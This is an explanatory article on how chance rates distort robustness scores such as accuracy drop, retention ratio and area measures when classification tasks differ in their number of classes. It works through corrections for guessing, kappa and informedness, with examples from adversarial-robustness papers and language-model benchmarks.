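# Comparing robustness across classification tasks with different chance rates

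## Accuracy, robustness and the chance rate

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might decide whether an X-ray shows a fracture, which of ten objects appears in a photograph, or which of four answers to an exam question is right. Its accuracy is the share of test items it classifies correctly. Its robustness is, loosely, how well it maintains that accuracy when the inputs change. Researchers measure robustness on tasks with two, ten or a thousand classes, and they often want to compare the results, for instance to learn whether one kind of data is harder to protect than another. But random guessing is right half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten, so equal accuracies, or equal losses of accuracy, do not necessarily mean the same thing on the two tasks.

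The letter M stands here for the number of classes or answer options that a task allows.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test items that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right after some change to the input. Three kinds of change are common, and robust accuracy means something slightly different for each.

In a worst-case attack, an adversary searches for a small change to each item that makes the classifier answer wrongly. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the percentage of test samples that a model still classifies correctly under such attacks, and estimates the worst case with AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. The estimate may be too high, because an item counts as robust if every attack in the battery fails on it, and a stronger attack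 might succeed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) attacks only the items that the classifier already gets right. Robust accuracy measured this way cannot exceed clean accuracy, and it depends on both how accurate the classifier was before the attack and how well it resists.

Random corruption involves no adversary. ImageNet-C, a widely used test, adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage to photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes 19 such corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are the same for every classifier, so robust accuracy here is an average over bad conditions rather than a worst case.

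When the test data come from a new source, the test items are different. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that accuracy drops by roughly 11–14% across many model designs on ImageNetV2, a fresh test set for the ImageNet classes, while the ranking of the models stays stable. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Because these renditions have no clean originals, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* uses ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes as its clean baseline, so the two accuracies come from different pictures.

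Two simple scores combine clean and robust accuracy into one number. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, in percentage points. The retention ratio is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. The ratio, or one minus the ratio, has many names. *CNS-Bench* (2025) defines robustness as a classifier's relative accuracy drop, and *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason about scientific images, calls the same quantity "predictive degradation".

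The drop in accuracy and the retention ratio can disagree. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathers published results for 186 models trained to withstand attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 98 models average 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, 38 models average 66.6% clean and 32.1% robust accuracy against attacks of the same permitted size. The drop is about 34 points on both, but the retention ratio, calculated from those averages, is 61% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 models therefore look as robust as the CIFAR-100 models when judged by the drop, and clearly more robust when judged by the ratio. Neither measure accounts for the number of classes.

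### What a guesser scores

The chance rate is the expected accuracy of answers that do not depend on the input. If class i makes up a share qᵢ of the test items and a guesser picks it with probability gᵢ, the guesser's expected accuracy is the sum of gᵢqᵢ over all classes. If the M classes are equally frequent, every qᵢ is 1/M and the sum is 1/M for any guessing strategy, including picking classes uniformly at random and always giving the same answer.

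When classes have unequal frequencies, different blind guessing strategies have different accuracies. Zheng, Zheng and Ran (2026), in *Crystal Structure Based Graph Neural Network And LLM Multi-Modal Approach*, trained a model to sort about 200,000 chemical compounds into four types of magnetic order. Non-magnetic compounds make up 59.48% of the collection, and the rarest type makes up 1.85%. A guesser who picks among the four types evenly gets 25%. One who names each type as often as it occurs gets the sum of the squared shares, 46.13%. One who always answers "non-magnetic" gets 59.48%. No blind strategy can beat this, because the sum of gᵢqᵢ is a weighted average of the class shares and cannot exceed the largest of them.

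Klingwort, Leach and Burger (2026), in *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing*, pooled 86 accuracy figures from 20 studies that classified satellite and aerial images. They tested fourteen features of the studies, including the type of model, the sensor and the number of classes. Only the share of the most common class had a significant effect, and it accounted for 61% of the variation in accuracy between studies. The sample is small, though the result largely held when they removed the one study that supplied 27 of the figures. The average accuracy was 90%, which a program could also get by always naming the more common class on a two-class task where that class makes up 90% of the examples.

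A task with more classes can have a higher chance rate than a task with fewer. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared language-model architectures on small formal puzzles and took the chance rate to be the accuracy of the best constant answer. In one puzzle, the model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether at least half of the bits in a string are 1. Ties count as "yes", so with eight bits "yes" is right 64% of the time. In another puzzle, the model must follow a trail of repeated symbols, and there are five possible answers: four symbols and "no such trail". In strings of eight symbols the trail usually breaks off, and "no such trail" is right 68% of the time. In strings of 32 symbols or more the trail hardly ever breaks off, so the answer is almost always one of the four symbols and the chance rate falls to about 25%, not the 20% that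 1/M would give.

A program can score above chance on exam questions without reading them, by learning which answers tend to be right. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested small models on 3,842 questions, all with four options except for 20 with three. Averaging one over the number of options gives a chance rate of 25.04%. A rule that always picks the option most often correct in the training data gets 28.09%. One of the untrained language models in the comparison scored 27.04%, which is above chance but below the rule's score.

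Where a question can have several right options, the chance rate depends heavily on how the guesser guesses. Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *CyberSOCEval*, wrote multiple-choice questions about computer security for language models. In the part on malicious software, a model earns credit only if it ticks every right option and no wrong one. Their calculation assumes nine options per question:

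- A guesser who first draws a number from one to nine, then ticks that many options at random, gets 0.63% of the questions.
- A guesser who always ticks a single option gets 4.3%, because 39% of the questions have just one right option and a random tick finds it one time in nine.

The second figure is almost seven times the first, on the same questions. Another definition of "random" gives an even lower figure. There are 511 ways to tick at least one of nine boxes, so picking one at random would succeed 0.2% of the time. The models scored between 23% and 34%, so they beat guessing whichever definition is used.

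A good blind strategy is also easy to miss. For the companion set, on reports about attackers, Deason and colleagues give a chance rate of 1.74% to 2.9%. The upper figure comes from always ticking two of the six options, because two is the most common number of right answers. But by their own count, 201 of the 588 questions have a single right option, so always ticking one option would score 5.7%. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) cautions, about its own baseline on a different kind of puzzle, that other uninformed strategies may score higher than drawing evenly from the possible answers.

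Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of correct answers within each class. With M classes, a program that always names the same class gets 100% on that class and 0% on the rest, so it scores 1/M however common the class is. *NeuroAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for models that read brain recordings, prefers balanced accuracy for this reason. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) instead compares the model with a guesser that draws answers at random, using the model's own answer frequencies. The gap between their scores then reflects what the model gets from the recording rather than from its tendency to give some answers more often than others.

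The chance rate is the expected accuracy of random guessing, so any one guesser will usually score somewhat above or below it. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculated a higher baseline for researchers who try several prompts on one small test set and report the best result. On 100 two-class items, the best of ten random guessers has an expected accuracy of 57.5%. In their experiments with six language models, more than a fifth of the results that beat the ordinary chance rate did not beat the expected best score from as many random guessers as there were prompts. A robust accuracy a few points above chance on a small test set may therefore be due to luck alone.

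### Two tasks, side by side

We can compare the measures with a made-up example in which one classifier works on a two-class task and another on a ten-class task. The classes in each task are equally frequent, so the chance rates are 50% and 10%. Both classifiers have the same clean accuracy before the inputs change.

| Task | Chance rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy drop | Retention ratio |
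|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 50% | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 74% |
| Ten classes | 10% | 95% | 55% | 40 points | 58% |

By both scores the two-class model looks more robust. It loses fewer points and keeps a larger part of what it had.

The chance rates make that verdict doubtful. If the change wiped out everything the two-class model could see in its inputs, it would still be right about half the time and could lose only 45 points. The ten-class model could lose 85. Lucky hits count towards robust accuracy in both cases, and the two-class model gets far more of them. (A worst-case attack can push accuracy below the chance rate, because the attacker steers the classifier towards wrong answers. A constant answer ignores the input and cannot be steered, so the chance rate is still what a program with no knowledge would score.)

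In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) call the retention ratio "relative robustness". They recommend it because they consider it independent of absolute performance, "enabling cross-model, and cross-dataset comparisons". They study object detectors, which are programs that find things in a picture and draw boxes around them. Random boxes score close to zero on any dataset, so differences in chance rate have little effect on the ratio for object detectors. Using it to compare a two-class task with a ten-class task would need separate justification, because their chance rates differ.

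### Three meanings of "comparable"

Part of the difficulty is that "which model is more robust?" can stand for at least three questions.

A hospital or a bank may only want to know how often the system will err in use. Under the changed inputs, the two-class model makes 30 mistakes in a hundred and the ten-class model makes 45, which answers that question. A lucky guess serves the user as well as a well-founded answer. Bunzel argues similarly that lower accuracy means more misclassifications, a worse experience for users and possibly lost revenue. A firm, he suggests, might accept a two-point loss of accuracy as an insurance premium against attacks, while a ten-point loss would make the model unusable. Correcting for guessing would only obscure such a decision.

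Another question is how far the system performs above guessing. Here the chance rate is the zero point, so the result depends on which guessing strategy is used. The usual measure is chance-corrected accuracy, which scores guessing as 0 and perfect performance as 1. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand works of art, applies the correction to each question separately because its questions have different numbers of options.

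To find out whether an attack or a blur has damaged what a model perceives, a researcher needs to measure how well the model tells the classes apart. Suppose the model weighs the evidence for each class and picks the class with the most. Going from two classes to ten means the true class has to beat nine others instead of one, and any of them may come out ahead by accident. Accuracy can therefore fall as classes are added even if the evidence is just as good, and it isn't obvious that subtracting lucky guesses corrects this.

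Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) faced this problem in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, when they compared attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits with attacks on classifiers of objects. Their score, a normalised area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength, requires equal chance rates, so they used ten classes for both tasks. They warned that the score would be misleading if one task had two classes and the other had ten, since "proportions correct are not comparable". They suggested using d′ (d-prime) instead, a measure from signal detection theory of how far the evidence for the true class exceeds the evidence for a wrong one, relative to the noise.

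## How robustness scores depend on the chance rate

The area score of Kunhardt and colleagues corrects for unequal clean accuracy but not for unequal chance rates. They attack a classifier at a range of strengths. The strength ε limits how far the attacker may change any pixel, and f(ε) is the accuracy that remains at that strength. Over an interval from ε₀ to ε₁, the score is

R = ∫ f(ε) dε / [ f(ε₀) × (ε₁ − ε₀) ],

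with the integral taken from ε₀ to ε₁. The integral is the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength. Dividing it by the length of the interval gives the average accuracy over the interval. Dividing that by f(ε₀), which is the clean accuracy when ε₀ is zero, gives the average retention ratio. A score of 1 means that the attack cost the model nothing at any strength, and a score near 0 means that the model got almost every attacked image wrong.

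### What dividing by clean accuracy repairs

Some datasets are easier to classify than others, even without an attack. ResNet50, a standard image network with 50 layers, reaches about 99% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST but only about 80% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Suppose an attack halved both accuracies at every strength. The average accuracies would be 49.5% and 40%, and the digit model would look more robust only because it started higher. Dividing each average by the model's clean accuracy gives both models a score of 0.5. Kunhardt and colleagues considered subtracting the clean accuracy instead, but decided against it because they wanted to measure how much accuracy a model loses relative to its starting level.

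They used the score to ask whether digits are inherently harder to attack than objects. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10 they made blended images, each the average of one digit and one photograph. A network can learn to name either the digit or the object in such a picture, so the task changes while the pictures stay statistically the same. For each of the four tasks they trained three kinds of network, twenty times each: LeNet, which is a small early convolutional network, ResNet50, and a network with a single hidden layer of 7,500 units. The attack was the fast gradient sign method. It works out, for every pixel, which direction of change raises the model's error, and moves all the pixels by ε in one step. They measured accuracy at nine strengths from 0 to 0.3 and joined the points with straight lines. These are the average scores of the fully trained networks:

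| Network | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 objects | Blended images, naming the digit | Blended images, naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 | 0.255 | 0.087 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.139 | 0.296 | 0.084 |
| One hidden layer | 0.313 | 0.034 | 0.150 | 0.023 |

Every network scores higher on digits than on objects. On the blended images, digit scores are still about three to six times as high as object scores, so the task itself affects the score. The images also affect it, since scores for naming digits are only about half as high on blended images as on MNIST. The one-step attack is weak, and the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger attack would widen or close the gap.

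All four tasks had ten classes and therefore a chance rate of 10%, but dividing by clean accuracy still leaves a small bias. A model that falls to chance as soon as the attack begins would score 0.10/0.99, or 0.101, on MNIST and 0.10/0.80, or 0.125, on CIFAR-10. This bias favours objects over digits, so it cannot explain why robustness scores were higher for digits.

The bias would be much larger if one task had two classes and the other had ten. Kunhardt and colleagues warned of this but did not calculate how large the error would be or test d′, which they suggested using instead.

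### What a model scores after losing everything

Suppose that a blur or some noise removes all trace of the classes, even at the lowest strength. Accuracy is then 1/M throughout the interval, and R equals 1/(M × clean accuracy). With a clean accuracy of 95%, that is 0.53 for two classes and 0.11 for ten. The other common scores shift as well:

| Classes | Accuracy at chance | Accuracy drop | Retention ratio, and R | Error at chance divided by clean error |
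|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45 points | 0.526 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 85 points | 0.105 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 94 points | 0.011 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 94.9 points | 0.001 | 20.0 |

All four models now perform at chance, yet the two-class model appears to retain half of its original ability. This distortion shrinks most between two and ten classes. The difference between a hundred and a thousand classes hardly matters, at least when clean accuracy is high.

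The same thing happens when the damage is partial. Write A for clean accuracy, and suppose that the change to the inputs destroys a share s of the model's accuracy above chance. The accuracy drop is then s(A − 1/M), and the retention ratio is 1 − s(1 − 1/(MA)). If A is 95% and s is one half, the two-class model loses 22.5 points and has a retention ratio of 0.76. The ten-class model loses 42.5 points and has a ratio of 0.55. (Whether s is itself a good measure of damage is a separate question.)

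Dividing by clean accuracy can make weak models look robust when their clean accuracy is near the chance rate, although the division was meant only to stop them from looking fragile. A two-class model that falls from 60% accuracy to the 50% chance rate scores 0.83, while one that falls from 95% to 50% scores 0.53. The weaker model scores higher because it had only ten points to lose.

Subtracting the chance rate without dividing leads to the opposite bias. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (Woods, Chen and Teuscher, 2019) measures the area between a classifier's accuracy curve and the flat line of a naive classifier. If accuracy falls roughly in a straight line, the area is about ½S(A − N), where A is the model's clean accuracy, N is the naive classifier's accuracy and S is the attack strength at which the model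 does no better than the naive classifier. On CIFAR-10, where N is 0.1, the paper compares one of its own networks with one that another group had trained to withstand attacks. The other group's network had 90.9% clean accuracy and an S of about 0.03, and scored 0.0124. The paper's own network had only 68.4% clean accuracy but an S of about 0.07, and scored 0.0197.

The area is a reasonable way to weigh accuracy against the strength a model can withstand on one dataset. But if a two-class model and a ten-class model both have 95% clean accuracy, and their accuracy falls linearly to chance at the same strength S, their areas are 0.225S and 0.425S. The ten-class model therefore looks almost twice as robust. The score of Kunhardt and colleagues would instead favour the two-class model, by 0.76 to 0.55. Dividing the area by A − N as well would give both models the same score.

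Error ratios, by contrast, can be independent of the number of classes. The mean corruption error, the usual score on ImageNet-C, divides a classifier's error rate under each corruption by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averages the results. Suppose that both classifiers either recognise an item or guess evenly among all M classes. A classifier that recognises a share k of the items then has an error rate of (1 − k)(1 − 1/M). The factor 1 − 1/M appears in both error rates, so it cancels in the ratio.

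Dividing a model's error rate by a reference model's makes the comparison depend on how good the reference model is at each task. In the running example, the two-class model has an error rate of 30% and the ten-class model 45%. If the reference model can only guess on both tasks, the ratios are 30/50 and 45/90, or 0.60 and 0.50, and the ten-class model scores better because its ratio is lower. If the reference model has an error rate of 40% on the two-class task and 50% on the ten-class task, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.90, and the two-class model scores better. This is not a problem within ImageNet-C, where the class list and the reference model are fixed, but it becomes one when someone builds the same kind of score for a second dataset and compares the two.

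### Accuracy below chance

The table above assumes that accuracy settles at the chance rate. Heavy random noise tends to have that effect, because the model can only guess when an image has no trace of its class. A worst-case attack can push accuracy below the chance rate, because the attacker only needs to find a change to each image that makes the model predict any wrong class, whether the task has two classes or a thousand.

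*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. This interval is divided into strips of width ε, labelled alternately negative and positive. The best classifier labels each number by its strip and is always right. But an attacker who may move each number by ε can always push it into a neighbouring strip, where the label is opposite. The classifier's accuracy then falls from 100% to zero, while random guessing would still get 50%.

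Attacks can push a trained network's accuracy below chance and close to zero. With ten classes, a model that stayed at chance throughout the attack would score at least 0.10 on the area measure, but the networks with one hidden layer scored 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and 0.023 when naming objects in blended images. Even these scores overstate accuracy under attack, because the straight line from clean accuracy to the first attacked point, at a strength of 0.0125, contributes 0.021 even if the model gets every attacked image wrong. A score of 0.023 therefore means that accuracy was near zero at almost every strength tested. Some of the CIFAR-10 curves rise again at high strengths. Kunhardt and colleagues expect this when the attack saturates the image, which brings accuracy back towards chance.

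The effect is more striking with two classes. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports attacks on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the written names of the classes. One of the paper's datasets, PCAM, consists of small images of lymph-node tissue, half of which show a tumour. CLIP got 52.02% of the clean images right and 0.08% of the attacked ones. Accuracy fell by 52 points, but 50 of those points are what random guessing would score on the clean images.

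If an attack can reduce accuracy to zero, the largest possible drop is the clean accuracy and the lowest possible retention ratio is zero, regardless of the number of classes. In that respect, two-class and ten-class scores are more comparable under strong attacks than under noise. Intermediate scores still have to be interpreted relative to the chance rate. For example, a robust accuracy of 40% is below the chance rate on a two-class task but four times the chance rate on a ten-class task.

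### The classifier that always gives one answer

Chance remains the baseline even for attacks that push accuracy below it, because an attack cannot change the output of a classifier that always gives the same answer. In the example with the strips, a classifier that always answers "positive" gets 50% with or without the attack, and Zhang and colleagues point out that no classifier does better under attack.

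A classifier's error under attack is the sum of its error on clean inputs and its boundary error. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. This share equals the accuracy drop. A constant classifier is useless, but it has no decision boundary, so all these measures rate it as perfectly robust, with a drop of zero and a retention ratio and area score of 1.

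Training for robustness can push a model toward a constant classifier. Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective if the model's output changes when an input moves within the attacker's reach. In the example with the strips, steadily increasing the penalty's weight leads to the constant classifier.

Something similar may have happened by accident in the experiment on digits and objects. After a single pass through the training data, the LeNet networks that named objects in blended images averaged 0.181, more than twice the 0.087 they reached when fully trained. The standard deviation was 0.195, larger than the average, which Kunhardt and colleagues attribute to no network having seen the same blended image twice. Another possibility is that one of the twenty networks had not yet learned anything and still gave a constant answer, which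 would have earned it a score of 1, the highest of the twenty. If the other nineteen scored about 0.14, the mean would be 0.181 and the standard deviation about 0.19. This explanation is a guess based only on those two summary figures.

With M classes, where M is more than two, the best achievable accuracy under a strong attack can be higher than 1/M. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, consider three items, one from each of three classes. If the attacker can turn all three into the same image, the classifier can do no better than name the most common class, which is right a third of the time when the classes are equally frequent. If the attacker can make any two of them look alike but never all three, an ambiguous image leaves only two candidates, and a classifier that picks one of them at random is right half the time.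 How far the best classifier can exceed the chance rate therefore depends on which classes the attacker can make look alike.

Existing training methods can fall well short of what is possible. Dai and colleagues used TRADES to train a classifier on the plane, bird and ship classes of CIFAR-10. At one attack strength, they could not get its error much below 60%, although a classifier exists that makes almost no errors on the same training images. With three classes, an accuracy of about 40% is only about seven points better than always giving the same answer.

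### Averages over tasks with different numbers of classes

Recent benchmarks still combine or compare raw scores from tasks with very different chance rates. *BRUCE* includes the relative accuracy drop in its robustness index and compares three sets of multiple-choice questions without correcting for guessing. It describes its chemistry questions as far more sensitive to image corruption than the other two sets, and notes that accuracy on the corrupted images often stays below 25%. But no model scored above 22% on the clean images either, and GPT-4.1, for example, only fell from 21.7% on clean images to 20.8% on corrupted ones.

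Xing and colleagues average robust accuracy over sixteen datasets, from PCAM with two classes to ImageNet with a thousand. CLIP without any defence averages 2.70% under their main attack. If the classes in each dataset were equally frequent, a constant classifier, which always gives the same answer, would average about 5.7%, and over half of that would come from PCAM. Under a stronger attack, seven of the thirteen models and defences they compare average below 5.7%. The comparison does not include a constant classifier, so a reader would not notice that these averages are lower than its score.

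Their own defence changes each image slightly before CLIP classifies it, to undo the attack. It raises average accuracy under the main attack to 39.17%, far above what a constant answer could achieve. On PCAM, the defence lifts accuracy from 0.08% to 52.85%, the fourth-largest gain among the sixteen datasets, but answering "tumour" every time would have brought nearly all of that gain. PCAM accounts for 3.3 of the 36.5 points by which the defence improves the average.

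Retention ratios, which divide accuracy under attack by accuracy without it, would make the comparison even more misleading. Xing and colleagues tested TeCoA, a version of CLIP retrained on attacked images. On PCAM, which has two classes of tissue image, its accuracy falls from 49.96% to 48.24% under attack, a retention ratio of 97%, but both accuracies are slightly below the 50% chance rate. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes of car, its accuracy falls from 20.91% to 8.76%, a ratio of 42%, but 8.76% is still about seventeen times the chance rate. The ratios therefore make TeCoA look much more robust on tissue images than on cars, even though its accuracy under attack is above chance only on cars.

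*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the same sixteen datasets and again averages the raw accuracies. In its tests, TeCoA gets 48.8% on PCAM both with and without the attack, and FARE, another retrained version of CLIP, gets 51.7% both times. A classifier that gave every image the same answer would produce this pattern, but equal accuracies alone do not prove that these models do so. FARE also gets 12.6% both times on EuroSAT, a ten-class set of satellite images with a chance rate of about 10%.

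They also report results for groups of datasets under a stronger attack. One group contains PCAM, EuroSAT, a texture dataset and an aircraft dataset. Giving the same answer for every image would average about 16% on these four, nearly all of it from PCAM and EuroSAT, which have the fewest classes. Five of the ten methods do worse than that, including CLIP without a defence, at 0.0%. The defence of Xing and colleagues averages 0.3% on the group, so its accuracy on PCAM cannot be much above 1%. Under the weaker attack in its original tests, its accuracy on PCAM was 52.85%, which looked like successful protection but was no better than guessing.

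## Correcting accuracy for guessing

Chance-corrected accuracy starts from a simple model of how right answers come about. The classifier knows the answer to a share k of the items and gets all of those right. On the rest it has no information and guesses, and with M equally frequent classes one guess in M succeeds. Its accuracy A is then

A = k + (1 − k)/M.

Solving for k gives

k = (A − 1/M) / (1 − 1/M).

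Corrected accuracy is the classifier's accuracy above chance divided by the maximum possible accuracy above chance. It is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect classifier.

Some multiple-choice exams apply the same correction as a marking rule. A right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses 1/(M − 1) points. With four options, a guesser gains a point on one question in four and loses a third of a point on each of the other three, so the average score is zero. A candidate with accuracy A averages A − (1 − A)/(M − 1) points per question. This simplifies to (MA − 1)/(M − 1), which is the formula for k with top and bottom multiplied by M.

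In the running example, the two-class model gets 70 of a hundred altered items right and 30 wrong. Under the marking rule, it loses a full point for each mistake, which leaves 40. The ten-class model gets 55 right and 45 wrong, but it loses only a ninth of a point for each mistake, which leaves 50.

| Task | Corrected clean accuracy | Corrected robust accuracy | Drop | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
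| Two classes | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 44% |
| Ten classes | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 53% |

By raw accuracy, the ten-class model had the larger drop and kept a smaller share of its clean score. Correcting for guessing reverses both comparisons, so the ten-class model now looks more robust.

The correction matters less when both tasks have many classes. In Bunzel's averages, it lowers the retention ratio from 61% to 56% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 47% on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-10 models still have the higher ratio, but by a smaller margin.

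Correcting for guessing also magnifies sampling error by a factor of M/(M − 1), which is 2 for two classes and about 1.1 for ten. If each model in the running example faced only a hundred altered items, the corrected scores of 0.40 and 0.50 would have standard errors of about 0.09 and 0.06, and the gap could easily be due to sampling error. With a thousand items each, the standard errors would be about 0.03 and 0.02.

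The share of corrected accuracy kept under attack is meaningless when accuracy on clean images is close to chance. On the tissue images, TeCoA was slightly below chance both before and under attack. Its corrected scores are −0.0008 and −0.035, which give a ratio of 44 even though accuracy fell.

### Kappa, balanced accuracy and informedness

Several older measures give the same number as chance-corrected accuracy when the classes are equally frequent, and different numbers when they are not.

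Cohen's kappa measures agreement, for instance between two doctors who diagnose the same patients. For a classifier, it measures agreement between the answers and the true labels. The formula is again (A − C)/(1 − C), but C is now the accuracy expected if the answers were unrelated to the labels. For each class, the share of items in that class is multiplied by the share of answers that name it, and C is the sum of these products. Computing kappa generally takes more than the accuracy figure, because C depends on how often the classifier names each class. If the classes are equally frequent, however, C is 1/M whatever the classifier answers, and kappa equals k.

 
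(*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) fixes C in advance for each of its tests, which correct the agreement between a language model's answers and its own later judgements of them.)

Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, can also be corrected for guessing, by subtracting 1/M from it and dividing the result by 1 − 1/M. For two classes, this adjusted balanced accuracy equals informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In tumour detection, for example, the hit rate h is the share of tumours that the classifier finds, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of healthy samples that it calls tumours. Balanced accuracy is then (h + 1 − f)/2, and the adjustment turns this into h − f. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, lists uses of h − f in memory research, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis, and shows that kappa equals h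 − f when the two classes are equally frequent.

Unequal class frequencies can distort the corrected score even when the imbalance is mild. *Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025) includes an Italian task from 2009 in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The original training set is evenly split, but the test set has 220 pairs where the sentence follows and 180 where it does not, so always answering "follows" scores 55%. With a chance rate of 1/M, here 1/2, this strategy gets a corrected score of 0.10, although its kappa and informedness are both zero. Using 55% as the chance rate brings its corrected score to zero too. The same change lowers the corrected score of the best 2009 system, which was right 71% of the time, from 0.42 to 0.36.

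All the measures differ more when the classes are more imbalanced. Suppose one of two classes makes up 90% of the items. A classifier that is right 90% of the time within each class and one that always predicts the common class both have 90% accuracy.

| Measure | Right 90% of the time in each class | Always names the common class |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected with a chance rate of 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
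| Corrected with a chance rate of 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0 |
| Informedness | 0.80 | 0 |

Neither version of chance-corrected accuracy distinguishes the two classifiers, because both versions depend only on accuracy. Kappa and informedness do distinguish them, but they give the first classifier different scores. On a test set with equal classes, the first classifier's kappa would be 0.80. A researcher who measured clean accuracy on a balanced set and robust accuracy on the unbalanced one would see kappa fall by a quarter, even though the classifier works as well as before. Informedness would stay at 0.80, so it is the safer choice when the mix of classes changes along with the inputs.

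According to Swets, Finley scored tornado forecasts by the percentage correct in 1884, and Gilbert objected a year later that a forecaster with no skill could score well if one outcome was common enough.

### Benchmarks with mixed numbers of options

Recent tests of language models correct for guessing mainly because their questions have different numbers of options. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on microeconomics and scored them with the exam rule. One of its results shows how much the correction can matter for robustness. GPT-4o was right 33.2% of the time when it could see the answer options while it reasoned about how to maximise profit, and 27.1% of the time when it saw them only afterwards. When it could see the options, it often plugged them into the formula and picked the one with the highest profit. The retention ratio is 82%, but with a chance rate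 of 25%, the model kept only about a quarter of its accuracy above chance.

The correction can also change which skill looks stronger. In *AesTest*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models on judging and improving photographs. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 44% of the questions on appreciation and 48% of those on creation, which ask, for instance, which crop of a picture looks best. After correction, it scored 0.25 on appreciation and 0.13 on creation. These figures imply chance rates of about 25% for appreciation and just under 40% for creation. Amateur photographers, who answered only a sample of the questions, got 40% right on each skill, which corrects to 0.20 for appreciation and 0.03 for creation.

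*FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, combines five answer formats. Guessing scores 0.5 on average on questions with several correct options and 0.25 on most other formats, so a raw score of 0.5 may show some understanding or none. One format accepts answers within a margin of error, and the benchmark sets that margin so that guessing also scores 0.25. It then corrects every item's score for guessing before averaging.

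When questions have different numbers of options, correcting item by item gives the easiest questions to guess the most influence on the average. *MuseBench* corrects this way for questions with four to eight options. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer loses a third of a point with four options and a seventh with eight. The gap between a right and a wrong answer is therefore 1.33 points with four options and 1.14 with eight. The average is still an unbiased estimate of k under the know-or-guess model, but luck affects it more than it would if all the questions had eight options.

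Raman and colleagues use "normalised accuracy" for the exam rule, but in EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used program for testing language models, it means accuracy adjusted for the length of the answer options, not for guessing. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that the harness adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the pieces of each option's text and counts the option with the highest total as the model's answer. Long options tend to have lower totals because they contain more pieces, so for the score named acc_norm, the harness divides each total by the option's length in bytes before choosing. The result is still the share of right answers, with the same chance rate as before. This adjustment may not remove the effect of length, because *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* finds that it often overcorrects and favours longer answers.

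### Partial knowledge

The know-or-guess model allows guesses to be unevenly spread. On *MuseBench* questions with five or more options, 28 models picked the first option 30.9% of the time, though it was right only 15.9% of the time. This bias barely affects the chance rate, because the right answer is about equally likely to be in any of the first few positions.

The model assumes that a classifier has no information about an item it fails to recognise, which is rarely true. A blurred photograph may still show that its subject is an animal. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animal and four of vehicle. A classifier that could only tell animals from vehicles would be right 20% of the time, and its corrected score would be 0.11. Under the model, this score means that the classifier recognises 11% of the pictures and has no information about the rest, but it actually has some information about every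 picture and never enough to identify the class.

Changing the number of options tests this premise. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, extra options should lower its chance of guessing correctly but leave k unchanged. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) provides a mild test by adding one option to the four-option version of CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Llama-3 8B falls from 78.5% to 76.9%, and its corrected score stays at 0.71, as expected under this premise. But Gemma-2 9B falls from 85.3% to 81.1%, and its corrected score drops from 0.80 to 0.76.

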